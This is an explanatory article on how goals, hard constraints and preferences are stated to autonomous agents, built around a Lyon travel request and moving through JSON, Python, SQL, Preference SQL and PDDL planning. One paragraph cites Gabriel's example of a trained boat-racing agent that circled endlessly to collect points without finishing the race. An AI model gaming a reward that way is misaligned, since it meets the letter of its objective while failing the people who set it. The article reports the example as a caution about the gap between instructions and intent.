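# Stating goals, constraints and preferences to autonomous agents

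## Agents, goals, constraints and preferences

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to bring about a result. Examples include thermostats, warehouse robots and AI systems built on language models that book travel or write software. People give an agent goals to achieve, constraints on what it may do along the way and preferences among the acceptable results, and the agent works out the steps. Researchers in automated planning, logic and machine learning have proposed many notations for these instructions, which differ in what they can express and in how exactly they specify the behaviour that would satisfy them.

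One short request is enough to bring out most of the difficulties. This one is an invention, and so are the journeys that might answer it:

> Get me to the meeting in Lyon by 9:00 on Tuesday, for at most 400 euros, without changing my other bookings. I would rather take the train, sleep at home on Monday, and not leave before 6:00.

Suppose the agent receives the request at noon on Monday and finds six options. Here, "leave" refers to the departure of the train or plane, and arrival in Lyon means arrival at the meeting.

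| Option | Journey | Price in euros | In Lyon by 9:00? | Constraint broken | Preference failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flight, Tuesday 06:30 to 08:10 | 180 | Yes | None | Take the train |
| B | Train, Monday 17:00 to 21:00 | 310 with hotel | Yes | None | Sleep at home |
| C | Train, Tuesday 05:10 to 08:50 | 140 | Yes | None | Not leave before 6:00 |
| D | Flight, Tuesday 07:40 to 09:20 | 90 | No | None | Take the train |
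| E | Train, Monday evening | 450 with hotel | Yes | At most 400 euros | Sleep at home |
| F | Train, Tuesday 06:10 to 08:40 | 30, by changing the traveller's existing Thursday ticket | Yes | No changes to other bookings | None |

### Agents, states and plans

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about ten definitions of "agent" and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change what it will read next and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat does qualify, as Franklin and Graesser acknowledge, so the definition does not require intelligence. The travel agent in the example also qualifies.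 It looks up a fare and buys a ticket, which changes the seats and the bank balance it will find the next time it checks.

Franklin and Graesser also separate two everyday uses of the word "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. The second use involves authority, which is what the agent may do on someone's behalf without asking again. Authority is easy to confuse with a limit. "At most 400 euros" caps the spending but does not quite permit the agent to spend 400 euros without checking first.

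A state is a description of how the world is at one moment. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, by Son and Pontelli, uses travel as its running example and writes a state as a list of true or false facts, such as that the traveller is at home, has money and has no ticket. An action turns one state into another. The paper describes each action by the facts that must hold before anyone can take it and the facts that it changes. Calling a taxi requires money and makes a taxi available. Riding a taxi requires an available taxi and changes where the traveller is. A collection of these descriptions is called an action model, and a planner is a program that uses the model to search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal.

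The planner returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions (or a scheme for choosing them) meant to reach the goal. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Banfield (1959) stressed that the acts in a plan are "mutually related as means", and he distinguished planning from opportunistic decisions taken one at a time. Option B is a plan in this sense because the hotel room is useless without Monday's train, and taking the train without booking the room would leave the traveller stranded for a night. A plan can also branch, for example by buying the ticket for C or, if that train is full, the ticket for A.

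A plan's trajectory is the whole sequence of states it passes through. For C, it runs from Monday night at home, through a platform before dawn, to Lyon at 08:50. The trajectory matters as well as its last state because some of the traveller's wishes concern the middle of the journey. For example, the traveller's location at nine on Tuesday doesn't show where they slept.

### Goals, hard constraints and preferences

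A goal is a condition that the agent is to make true or, as with a thermostat, keep true. *General agents contain world models* (2025) formally defines a goal as a pair consisting of a set of goal states and an operator that fixes the time horizon for reaching them. In the request, the set contains every state in which the traveller is at the meeting, and the horizon is 9:00 on Tuesday. Option D gets the traveller there twenty minutes late, so it misses the goal, and its low price cannot make up for that.

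A hard constraint is a condition that rules out any plan that breaks it. The request contains two, the 400-euro limit and the requirement to leave the bookings untouched, and they exclude E and F. F is the cheapest option in the table and the only one that satisfies all three preferences, so an agent that considered only the goal, the preferences and the price would pick it.

Goals and hard constraints are both conditions that a plan must meet, but a plan can satisfy every constraint without achieving the goal. An agent that stays idle all Monday and Tuesday breaks neither constraint, because it spends nothing and changes no booking, but it fails to get anyone to Lyon. Banfield made nearly the same distinction among a person's ends, between the active elements, which the person seeks, and the contextual ones, which the person does not seek but cannot give up without loss. In his example,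 a man burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar, which achieved the end he sought but destroyed something he needed to keep.

A constraint can apply to the last state or to the whole trajectory, and the choice changes which plans survive. Imagine an agent that swaps the Thursday ticket to obtain a cheap fare and swaps it back on Tuesday morning. Judged by the last state alone, the other bookings are intact. Judged by the trajectory, the agent broke the constraint on Monday. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on planning fictional scenarios, adds a practical reason for stating such conditions over the trajectory. Its example is the condition that an embargo can be in force only while a cartel holds together. A writer who attached this to individual actions would have to repeat it for every action that might split the cartel, whereas a trajectory constraint needs stating only once.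 (The phrase "hard constraints" also has another use: Anthropic applies it to limits that the company itself sets on its model Claude, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. In the travel request the limits come from the user.)

Preferences, also called soft constraints, rank the plans that already meet the goal and the hard constraints. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006), which extends the standard language of planning competitions, defines a soft constraint as a condition that the user would prefer to see satisfied but will accept failing if satisfying it would take too many resources or conflict with something else. Son and Pontelli give the example of a traveller who has to reach the airport and likes taxis better than driving. When no taxi is available, the traveller drives if the taxi is only a preference, but if it is a hard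 constraint, no plan exists and the traveller stays at home.

The same is true of the Lyon request, in both directions. If the agent treats the three preferences as hard constraints, no option remains, because A, B and C each fail one of them. If it treats the clause about other bookings as a preference, F becomes eligible again, with one failure like the other three but a much lower price. Misclassifying a wish therefore changes the answer even when the agent has recorded every word correctly.

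That leaves A, B and C, and the request gives no way to choose among them. Gerevini and Long identify this as the complicated case, in which two plans satisfy different sets of soft constraints and neither set contains the other. Counting broken preferences does not help, because each journey breaks one. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which plans the order of updates to a computer system's settings, penalises a plan for each broken preference in order to favour the plan that satisfies the most. With equal penalties, the three journeys would tie. C costs the least, but the traveller set a price ceiling and did not ask for the lowest fare, so an agent that chose C on price would be adding a preference of its own.

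### Intent and specification

Intent is everything the user wants from the agent, including what the user has not said. A specification is a written statement of intent against which someone can check behaviour. The Lyon request is a looser specification than it appears under the two readings fixed above, about leaving and arriving. A passenger on a 06:30 flight has to leave home well before 6:00, so if the traveller's real concern is sleep, A fails two preferences instead of one. A passenger who gets off a train at 08:50 has ten minutes to cross Lyon, so C misses the goal if the meeting is not near the station. On those readings, B is the best option, even though the wording of the request is the same.

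People often cannot supply the missing parts when asked. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. One traveller said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Another, travelling with a child, wanted restaurants that suited children, but realised what that meant to her only when she read a review calling one place the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited. The travel agents expected this. One asks new clients about memorable past trips, and concluded from a story about a dinner in Paris that food should shape the next itinerary. Seventeen interviews, with travellers recruited through a university's own channels, cannot establish how common such half-formed wants are, but they do show that some wants take shape only during planning, too late for an initial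 questionnaire to collect.

A familiar way for an agent to go wrong is to follow instructions too literally. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and writes of closing the "instruction-intention gap". His examples are King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled endlessly, collecting a high score without finishing the race. Gabriel adds that closing the gap would not be enough, since intentions can themselves rest on a mistake. For example, a traveller may intend to travel on a particular Tuesday but have the wrong date in mind.

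An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask about it or fill it in. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In a later explanation of the document, OpenAI also expects a model acting as an agent to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The two instructions are compatible if the agent decides whether to ask by considering how much harm a wrong guess would do. It can harmlessly guess which seat the traveller likes, but if it guesses what "leave" means and then buys a non-refundable ticket, it could waste 180 euros.

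### The form of a statement and what it means

Any notation for agents will change the wording of the request, and it takes some care to say when the new version still means the same thing. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. Syntax is the form of an expression and the rules for building it, and semantics is its meaning. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event.

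For goals, behaviour is the counterpart of the event. In Abel and Ho's account, a goal statement refers to a preference ordering over policies, where a policy is a rule giving the action to take in each state. In other words, an instruction's meaning is how it sorts everything the agent might do. The Lyon request sorts the six options into three acceptable ones, which it leaves unranked, and three unacceptable ones. Another wording, or a statement in formal logic, has the same meaning if it sorts these and all other possible journeys the same way.

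Different sets of numbers can express the same preferences. Suppose that a traveller scores A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 35, 25 and 15 (the old ones times ten, plus five) lead to the same choices, including choices between gambles, such as a standby ticket that may or may not turn into a seat. A score of 7 has meaning only through the ordering it helps to produce. Everyday goals are seldom exactly equivalent. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" are semantically similar, as Abel and Ho say, but someone who skips dinner achieves the first and not the second. Even when two goals mean nearly the same thing, their form can affect how hard it is to plan for them. Abel and Ho point out that a person might still choose between these two with care, because it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

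Two statements can also look interchangeable when they are not, which is the more dangerous case. Son and Pontelli give the example of a user who wants to avoid taxis. One formula requires that the user never call a taxi from home, and another requires that no taxi ever be available at home. If a taxi happens to be waiting outside during a plan but nobody called it, the plan satisfies the first formula and violates the second. In the Lyon request, "sleep at home on Monday" and "do not book a hotel" differ in the same way if the traveller has a friend in Lyon with a spare bed, because staying with the friend satisfies only the second.

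Some forms cannot express certain meanings. For example, a notation might describe only the last state of a trip, recording the place, the time and the money spent. It could not distinguish a trip that included a night at home from one that included a night in a hotel if both ended in the same place at the same time, having cost the same.

Abel and Ho report a theorem they proved with five colleagues in 2021 about reward functions, which state a goal by attaching numbers to an agent's experiences. For some divisions of policies into good and bad, no reward function that depends only on the most recent state gives every good policy a higher total than every bad one. For example, suppose a traveller will accept going to Lyon and back by train, or there and back by plane, but no mixture. If the state in Lyon does not record how the traveller arrived, the numbers for the return leg would have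 to put the train above the plane to favour the first pattern and the plane above the train to favour the second, which is impossible. Adding the outward journey to the state removes the difficulty, so what a notation can express depends partly on what its states describe.

Plans made separately for each goal can also fail when an agent combines them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has one best route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and another to the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before working out a route. Likewise, an agent cannot handle the Lyon request by finding the best journey for each clause and blending the results. It needs one statement that contains all the clauses, each in its proper class.

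A language for that statement must be able to express what counts as success, what is forbidden and what is preferred. The definition of success must exclude D. The prohibitions must exclude E, and also F despite its price and convenience. For preferences, the language must at least let the traveller say whether a night at home matters more than the train or a later start, because A, B and C remain tied until someone specifies this.

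## What data formats, programs and database queries can say

A programmer passing the Lyon request to an agent would probably start with a notation already in daily use. JSON is a text format in which programs exchange data, Python is a general-purpose programming language, and SQL is the standard language for querying databases. All three can record the request's words and numbers, but each loses a different part of what the traveller meant.

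### The request in three notations

In JSON, the request becomes a set of named fields:

```json
{
  "destination": "Lyon",
  "arrive_by": "Tuesday 09:00",
  "budget": 400,
  "change_other_bookings": false,
  "prefer": ["train", "home on Monday night", "leave after 06:00"]
}
```

The file contains every clause, and a person can read it easily, but the JSON standard defines only which texts are well formed. The line `"budget": 400` pairs a name with a number, and the standard does not define what a program must do with them. One program could treat 400 as a ceiling, another as an amount to aim for and a third as money already paid, and all three would be using the format correctly. A program may also skip fields it does not recognise. An agent that skipped `change_other_bookings` would choose F, and the file would still be valid. The preferences have an order because JSON lists always do,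 but the format has no way to show whether the traveller cares most about the train or merely mentioned it first.

A short Python script has the opposite strengths:

```python
for train in search_trains("Lyon", day="Tuesday", not_before="06:00"):
    if train.arrival <= "09:00" and train.price <= 400:
        buy(train)
        break
```

Here the number 400 has a definite effect, since the script cannot buy a ticket that costs more. But suppose that `search_trains` lists only trains with new tickets on sale. The only such train on Tuesday morning is C, which the search omits because it leaves at 05:10. The script ends without an error, but the traveller has no ticket. The script never checks flights or Monday's trains, because the programmer turned two of the preferences into fixed steps.

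The script does not record that the traveller would give up the train but not the deadline, or the purpose of the task. A second program that took over after the failure could not tell from these four lines that flight A would have been acceptable. The programmer could add branches for flights and hotels, but would have to foresee each one. An assertion, which halts a program when a condition fails, would detect an overpriced ticket but not find a better one.

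For SQL, suppose that a database already holds the six options in a table called `journeys`:

| id | price | on_time | changes_booking | train | home | after_six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| B | 310 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | 140 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | 90 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| E | 450 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| F | 30 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

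The goal and the two hard constraints then fit into one query:

```sql
SELECT id FROM journeys
WHERE on_time = 'yes' AND price <= 400 AND changes_booking = 'no';
```

The query returns A, B and C, which is the right set, so SQL comes closest of the three. However, the result is only a list of rows, and running the query doesn't book a seat. SQL can add, change and delete rows, but adding a row to a table of bookings reserves nothing unless another program monitors the table and makes the purchase. The query also depends on someone having put the possibilities into the table beforehand. Row B exists because a person or program had already worked out that Monday's train requires a hotel. The arrival times are present records about Tuesday, copied from a timetable, and the query cannot refer to the state in which the traveller actually walks into the meeting.

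These gaps follow from each notation's purpose. JSON lets programs written in different languages exchange data, and a bank and a weather station can both use it because each can decide what its fields mean. Python gives a computer steps to carry out. SQL retrieves and maintains records that many users share. None of these jobs requires a way to state what somebody wants to happen in the world.

### Declarative queries and goals stored as data

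SQL is already declarative. The author of a query describes the rows wanted and the database works out how to find them, much as the author of a goal describes a result and leaves the steps to the agent. A goal differs from a query in that it describes a state of the world to bring about, not just data to retrieve. If no journey in the table reaches Lyon on time, the query returns an empty result and the database has worked correctly. An agent that came back with nothing would have missed its goal, perhaps needlessly, since it might have reached Lyon by a means not listed in the table, such as a hired car. The steps a database chooses are also limited to the order in which it reads and combines tables, and do not include actions in the world, such as moving a traveller.

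A better objection is that any general-purpose language can encode a goal as data. In Python, for instance, one line is enough:

```python
goal = {"place": "Lyon", "by": "Tuesday 09:00"}
```

This is true, and programmers often write planners in general-purpose languages. But one program might search for journeys until it found one that satisfied this line, while another printed the same line on a luggage label. The line is a goal in the first case only because of how the program uses it. In Abel and Ho's terms, the line has a syntax, and the program that reads it supplies the ordering over behaviour that would give it a meaning. Anyone who writes a goal this way has to know how that particular program works.

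Like any other program that reads the JSON file, a language model has to supply the meaning of the fields, but it does so by inference. It would probably take `budget` as a ceiling, because people usually mean that. It might or might not take the list of preferences as a ranking, and nothing in the file would show either reading to be wrong.

### Constraints on data and constraints on behaviour

Data formats and databases have constraints that are easy to mistake for constraints on an agent. A schema describes the shape data must have. A schema for the JSON file could require `budget` to be a positive number, so a checking program would accept 400 and reject "cheap". An integrity constraint similarly limits what a database can store. If a table of bookings includes `CHECK (price <= 400)`, the database rejects any row with a higher price.

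The check controls only which rows the table accepts, so it does not enforce the traveller's ceiling on spending. If an agent buys E on a railway's website and then tries to record the purchase, the database rejects the row, but the traveller has still spent 450 euros and the table now lacks a ticket that exists. The check would also accept two tickets at 250 euros each, which together exceed the ceiling, because it examines one row at a time.

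The clause about other bookings fits even less well because it concerns a change, and the table is as valid after an agent swaps Thursday's ticket as it was before. A trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes, could compare the old row with the new one and block the swap if the agent makes it through that database. An integrity constraint can therefore limit what an agent does if the agent can act only through the database, but not if it also has a web browser and a credit card.

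### Preference SQL

Standard SQL has no good place for the traveller's three preferences. Adding them to the `WHERE` clause turns them into hard constraints, and the query returns nothing. Leaving them out returns every acceptable journey, a list that becomes useless when it runs to thousands of rows. *Preference SQL* (Kießling and Köstler, 2001) describes both outcomes as the usual experience of online shoppers, who filled in a search form carefully, learned that no hotel or flight matched, and then deleted entries until the site returned too many irrelevant offers. The paper proposes extending SQL with a `PREFERRING` clause for wishes that a result should meet as closely as possible.

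The extension is based on comparisons of the form "I like A better than B". *Foundations of Preferences in Database Systems* (Kießling, 2001) defines a preference as a strict partial order, meaning a "better than" relation that is irreflexive (nothing is better than itself) and transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Together, these properties rule out cycles, which would make something better than itself. The order is partial because it can leave two values unranked. For example, a traveller can prefer trains to flights without preferring either flights or coaches to the other.

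Each simple preference applies to one column. For example, `duration AROUND 14` favours 14-day trips or, if there are none, those closest to that length. Other simple preferences favour the lowest or highest value, values on a list of favourites, or values not on a list of dislikes. The user then combines these preferences in one of two ways.

`AND` treats preferences as equally important and combines them by the Pareto principle from economics. One row is better than another, or "dominates" it, if it is better on at least one preference and equal or better on all the rest. `CASCADE` treats preferences as ordered by importance, so a later one matters only between rows that tie on the earlier ones. This is lexicographic combination, which works the way words are sorted in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

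Under a "best matches only" rule, the query returns the rows that satisfy every preference perfectly. If there are none, it returns every row that no other row dominates. Kießling and Köstler illustrate this with a small table of old-timer cars. The buyer would like a white car or, failing that, a yellow one, and considers it equally important that the car be about 40 years old. In the `PREFERRING` clause, `ELSE` ranks yellow below white, and `AND` combines the colour and age preferences.

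The query also asks for two measures of how well each car fits. `LEVEL` gives 1 for white, 2 for yellow and 3 for any other colour, and `DISTANCE` gives the number of years from 40. With those values filled in for all six cars, the outcome is easy to check:

| Car | Colour | Age | Level | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maggie | white | 19 | 1 | 21 | Returned |
| Bart | green | 19 | 3 | 21 | Maggie is the same age and a better colour |
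| Homer | yellow | 35 | 2 | 5 | Returned |
| Selma | red | 40 | 3 | 0 | Returned |
| Smithers | red | 43 | 3 | 3 | Selma is the same colour and closer to 40 |
| Skinner | yellow | 51 | 2 | 11 | Homer is the same colour and closer to 40 |

No car is a perfect match, and the three that remain are different compromises. The answer includes the levels and distances, so the buyer can see how far each car falls short of their preferences. Kießling and Köstler contrast this with search engines that rank results by a score without explaining what the score means.

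The word "equal" in the Pareto definition can be read in two ways. Suppose the table also held a green car aged 41. Selma is closer to 40, and both colours are on the third level. If red and green count as equally good, Selma dominates the green car. If only identical colours count as equal, the two cars are unranked and the query returns both. According to the current Preference SQL manual, the first reading is the default because students' feedback showed that it matches what users expect, but users can select the other.

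The Lyon request now fits into a single query:

```sql
SELECT id FROM journeys
WHERE on_time = 'yes' AND price <= 400 AND changes_booking = 'no'
PREFERRING train = 'yes' AND home = 'yes' AND after_six = 'yes';
```

The query returns A, B and C, because each fails one preference that the other two satisfy. Without the condition on bookings, it returns only F, which satisfies all three preferences and so dominates the rest. Removing the price ceiling only adds E, which does as well as B on every preference, and removing the deadline only adds D, which does as well as A. In standard SQL, deleting one of several conditions joined by `AND` can add rows to the answer but never remove any. In a preference query, a newly admitted row can dominate all the others and remove them from the answer, so forgetting a single hard constraint can replace every acceptable row with an unacceptable one.

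`CASCADE` breaks the tie if the traveller puts the preferences in order. If a night at home matters most, then the train, then the later start, the first step eliminates B and the second eliminates A, leaving C. Each journey wins under two of the six possible orders, those that put the preference it fails in last place. For these options, the agent therefore only needs to ask which preference the traveller would give up first. Learning only that the night at home comes first would not be enough, because A and C would still tie.

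Another clause, `BUT ONLY`, sets a minimum standard for compromises. Kießling and Köstler give the example of a customer who wants a trip of about two weeks starting around 3 July and will not accept a deviation of more than two days in either the length or the start date. According to the manual, the database applies `WHERE` first, then `PREFERRING`, then `BUT ONLY`. Suppose a programmer had made "no changes to other bookings" a fourth preference, placed it after the other three with `CASCADE`, and used `BUT ONLY` to insist on it. F would beat A, B and C on the first three preferences and eliminate them. `BUT ONLY` would then remove F, and the traveller would be told that no journey exists. A condition the traveller insists on therefore belongs in `WHERE`, which the database applies before it compares journeys by preference.

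### How the extension performed

Preference SQL worked with existing databases. A layer of software between the application and the database translated each preference query into standard SQL. The translated query gives each row a level for each preference and keeps a row only if no other row is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one. Preferences of this kind therefore add convenience but no new expressive power. Troumpoukis, Konstantopoulos and Charalambidis (2017), in *An extension of SPARQL for expressing qualitative preferences*, concede the same about their version for SPARQL, a query language for linked data on the web. But they argue that a separate clause shows more cleanly what the query's author intended, both to people and to the software that optimises the query.

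To test how fast their approach ran, Kießling and Köstler used the database of a busy German job site, with nearly 1.4 million profiles of job seekers and 74 attributes for each. Hard conditions first cut the candidates to 300, 600 or 1,000. They then applied four further wishes in three ways: as conditions that a candidate had to meet in full, as conditions of which one was enough, and as a Pareto combination. They ran everything on a workstation comparable to a 332-megahertz Pentium II and concluded that their approach was impressively efficient. The test covered only searches that hard conditions had already narrowed to 1,000 candidates or fewer.

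Larger searches are harder because the simplest method compares every row with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rows. Grasmann, Pichler and Selzer (2023), in *Integration of Skyline Queries into Spark SQL*, built a Pareto operator into Spark SQL, a system for querying data spread over many machines. (Database researchers call the undominated rows a skyline.) Their operator ran far faster than the same queries translated into standard SQL. They rightly call the translated queries error-prone. The hotel query they print as an example has one comparison the wrong way round, so it would keep a hotel even if another had the same price and a better rating.

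### Whether a weighted sort is enough

In 2008 a student looking for a thesis subject tried to interest the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, in the idea. Urbański, in *proposal*, a message to their mailing list, gave the example of a buyer who cares equally about a computer's memory and its processor speed. Stephen van den Berg replied that a properly weighted `ORDER BY`, the standard SQL clause for sorting, could already do this. Urbański answered with four computers:

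| Computer | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| comp1 | 100 | 80 |
| comp2 | 80 | 100 |
| comp3 | 100 | 70 |
| comp4 | 60 | 60 |

The preference query returns comp1 and comp2. Sorting by memory and then by speed, as van den Berg suggested, keeps all four computers and puts comp3 second, ahead of comp2, although comp3 is not better than comp1 in any respect. The sort treats memory as more important than speed, which the buyer never said. Van den Berg is right about `CASCADE`, because sorting by one column and then another gives a lexicographic order, and the rows tied at the top are those `CASCADE` would return.

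Sorting on a weighted sum of the two columns is a stronger alternative. With equal weights, comp1 and comp2 tie at the top, as they should. But a fifth computer with 88 for both memory and speed could never come first, even though none of the others dominates it and a buyer who wants a balanced machine might well choose it. If memory has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, comp1 scores 80 + 20w and comp2 scores 100 − 20w, so at least one of them always scores 90 or more, while the fifth computer always scores 88. Exasol's *Skyline* documentation, which describes a commercial version of the extension, says more generally that reducing several columns to one number discards information and can miss the best result.

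Scores also force a comparison between every pair of rows. Troumpoukis and colleagues mention someone who prefers original films to their sequels. That person ranks *Star Wars* above *The Empire Strikes Back* and has not compared either with *Die Hard*, but any set of scores would place *Die Hard* above, below or level with each of them. Weights are useful when a user knows how much of one thing they would trade for another, as with penalties attached to preferences over plans. The Lyon traveller has not given any such rates, so an agent that used weights would have to invent them.

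Another participant in the PostgreSQL discussion, Kevin Walker, wrote the computer query by hand in standard SQL to show that it was possible. Urbański pointed out that Walker's version would return nothing in the easiest case, where one computer has both the most memory and the fastest processor.

### What became of the extension

Preference SQL went on sale in 1999, and the e-commerce company Intershop built it into its shop software. Kießling and Hafenrichter (2002), in *Optimizing Preference Queries for Personalized Web Services*, expected that building preferences into the database itself would improve performance, but noted that this required close cooperation from database manufacturers, which was "not easy to obtain".

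The PostgreSQL developers did not adopt it either. Josh Berkus told Urbański that the project was reluctant to support new syntax for approximate queries because no standard existed for them. Urbański accepted this and began to consider other subjects. Later that year, in *WIP* ("work in progress"), Eder offered the same developers working code for a skyline operator and noted that even the newest SQL standard did not include one.

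The extension survives on a smaller scale. According to the Preference SQL website, Markus Endres now maintains the university version, a Java program that still works as a layer on top of an ordinary database. Its users write `PRIOR TO` where the original had `CASCADE`. The database company Exasol sells its own version. *Preference Analytics in EXASolution* (Mandl, Kozachuk and colleagues, including Kießling, 2015) describes this version, whose users can also attach `PREFERRING` to commands that update or delete rows. In 2023, Grasmann and colleagues still had to add the operator to Spark SQL themselves. These sources report only commercial and procedural obstacles, and no fault in the meaning of the clause.

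### Queries that carry their purpose

Even with `PREFERRING`, a query doesn't include the reason someone sent it. This matters more with AI agents because they send so many queries. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a test of OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases. The model tried each task twice and averaged 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. In about one in ten of those queries, it tried to get the whole answer. It used the others to explore tables and columns or try out part of the solution.

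To measure how much of this work was repetition, the same group had a smaller model make 50 independent attempts at each problem in a standard test of turning questions into SQL. Often fewer than 10 to 20 per cent of the component operations in those attempts were distinct, so a database that detected the overlap could avoid most of the computation. If it could also identify exploratory queries, it could answer them only as precisely as needed.

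Liu and colleagues therefore propose that agents send "probes" instead of bare queries. A probe contains one or more SQL queries and a "brief", a note in ordinary language that states the agent's goal, whether it is still exploring or working on a solution, how exact the answers must be and which queries matter most. A second agent, inside the database, reads the brief and decides which queries to run, in what order and how precisely. An agent that wants a rough comparison of sales on the two American coasts could ask for figures from any two states on each coast and let the database choose the states whose figures take the least computation.

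In an early brief for the Lyon trip, the agent might say that it is checking whether any journey exists and that rough prices will do. Prices accurate to within 5 per cent would put all six options on the correct side of the 400-euro limit. An error of 15 per cent could make option E appear to cost 383 euros, so the agent would need to send another brief asking for exact prices before buying anything.

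The evidence for briefs is indirect. When Liu and colleagues gave the o3 agent background information, such as which column held the relevant data, its average number of queries fell from 12.67 to 10.38. But that information went to the agent, whereas a brief goes from the agent to the database, and they report no trial of one. They also do not settle how a database should derive a degree of accuracy from a sentence. Like the JSON file, a brief has the weakness that its meaning depends on the program that reads it. It also governs only how the database answers, so an agent that wrote "the limit is 400 euros" in a brief could still spend 450.

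The proposal comes closer to describing future states when it deals with updates. An agent looking for a replacement crew for a delayed flight, for example, could copy the database into several branches, try a different assignment in each, and discard all but one. Neon, a company whose database supports such branches, saw agents create 20 times as many as people did and undo changes 50 times as often. A travel agent could swap the Thursday ticket in a branch and inspect the resulting bookings. But the bookings would not show whether the railway would permit the swap or what it would charge to reverse it, because they don't describe what the action requires or what it changes in the world.

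## How planning from a goal differs from running a program

Planners have the description of actions that the database branches lacked, which lets them start from a goal instead of a list of steps.

### What a program and a goal each specify

Suppose a script has two lines, one that buys a ticket for train C and one that has the traveller board it. The script means whatever happens when a computer runs those lines in order. From a given starting state, there is one course of events, which may end in an error. The goal of being at the meeting in Lyon by nine on Tuesday picks out all the plans that would get the traveller there on time, but it contains no lines to run.

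*Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of a planning problem. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, an initial state s₀ and a goal predicate g. T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is impossible in s. The predicate g returns 1 for goal states and 0 for all others. A sequence of actions starting from s₀ solves the problem if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last state is a goal state.

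Nothing else counts under this definition, so booking an unnecessary hotel room in Lyon and then taking train C solves the problem just as well as taking train C alone.

A planner is also a program, and given the same inputs it will usually return the same plan. It differs from the script when circumstances change. A new timetable changes which plans reach the goal, but it doesn't change the script's two lines.

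### The trip in PDDL

Most researchers write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from 1998. It took over its central idea from STRIPS, a planning system of 1971 that described each action by its preconditions (what it requires) and its effects (what it changes). Facts are built from predicates, such as `at`, and objects, such as `home`. The trip needs two actions:

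```lisp
(:action buy
  :parameters (?leg)
  :precondition (and (on-sale ?leg) (>= (budget) (price ?leg)))
  :effect (and (ticket ?leg) (decrease (budget) (price ?leg))))

(:action travel
  :parameters (?leg ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (ticket ?leg) (route ?leg ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from)) (not (ticket ?leg))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks, which the planner fills with objects. The objects, the initial state and the goal go in a separate part:

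```lisp
(:objects home lyon-monday lyon-by-9 lyon-late
          train-c flight-a train-b hotel flight-d train-e thursday-train)
(:init (at home) (ticket thursday-train) (= (budget) 400)
  (on-sale train-c)  (= (price train-c) 140)  (route train-c home lyon-by-9)
  (on-sale flight-a) (= (price flight-a) 180) (route flight-a home lyon-by-9)
  (on-sale train-b)  (= (price train-b) 220)  (route train-b home lyon-monday)
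  (on-sale hotel)    (= (price hotel) 90)     (route hotel lyon-monday lyon-by-9)
  (on-sale flight-d) (= (price flight-d) 90)  (route flight-d home lyon-late)
  (on-sale train-e)  (= (price train-e) 360)  (route train-e home lyon-monday))
(:goal (at lyon-by-9))
```

The simplest version of PDDL has no clock, so this model treats "in Lyon by nine" as one place and "in Lyon too late" as another. A leg is anything that takes the traveller from one place and time to a later one, so a night in a hotel counts as a leg from Monday evening to Tuesday morning. The prices of B and E are now split between the train fare and a 90-euro room. PDDL 2.1 added numbers to the language in 2003. They let the model keep a running total of spending, which the database check on single rows could not do.

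The model enforces the traveller's other hard constraint by having no action that exchanges a ticket, so no plan can include the swap in option F. An author who wanted to allow swaps, but never of Thursday's ticket, could write the prohibition as a condition on the whole trajectory, which the later version PDDL3 allows.

### Searching for a plan

A simple planner works forwards from the initial state. At the start the traveller has no usable ticket, so `travel` is impossible and the planner can only apply `buy`, in six ways. It records the six states that would result and takes them up in turn. In the first, the traveller holds a ticket for train C and has 260 euros left. From there the planner could buy five of the six legs (E now costs too much) or travel on C. Travelling produces a state in which `(at lyon-by-9)` is true, so the planner stops and returns two steps:

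1. `(buy train-c)`
2. `(travel train-c home lyon-by-9)`

It considered thirteen states, including the initial one, without buying anything. It returned C rather than A only because the file lists C first.

Suppose that train C sells out before the agent buys the ticket. The two-line script fails at its first line and contains no alternative. The planner needs only `(on-sale train-c)` removed from its input, and the same search then returns flight A. If A sells out too, the planner finds a plan with four steps: buy train B, buy the hotel room, take the train, stay the night. Nobody wrote a line connecting Monday's train with a hotel. The planner combines them because the train leads only to `lyon-monday`, and the room is the only leg that continues from there. The same search rejects train E, because buying its ticket leaves 40 euros and the room costs 90.

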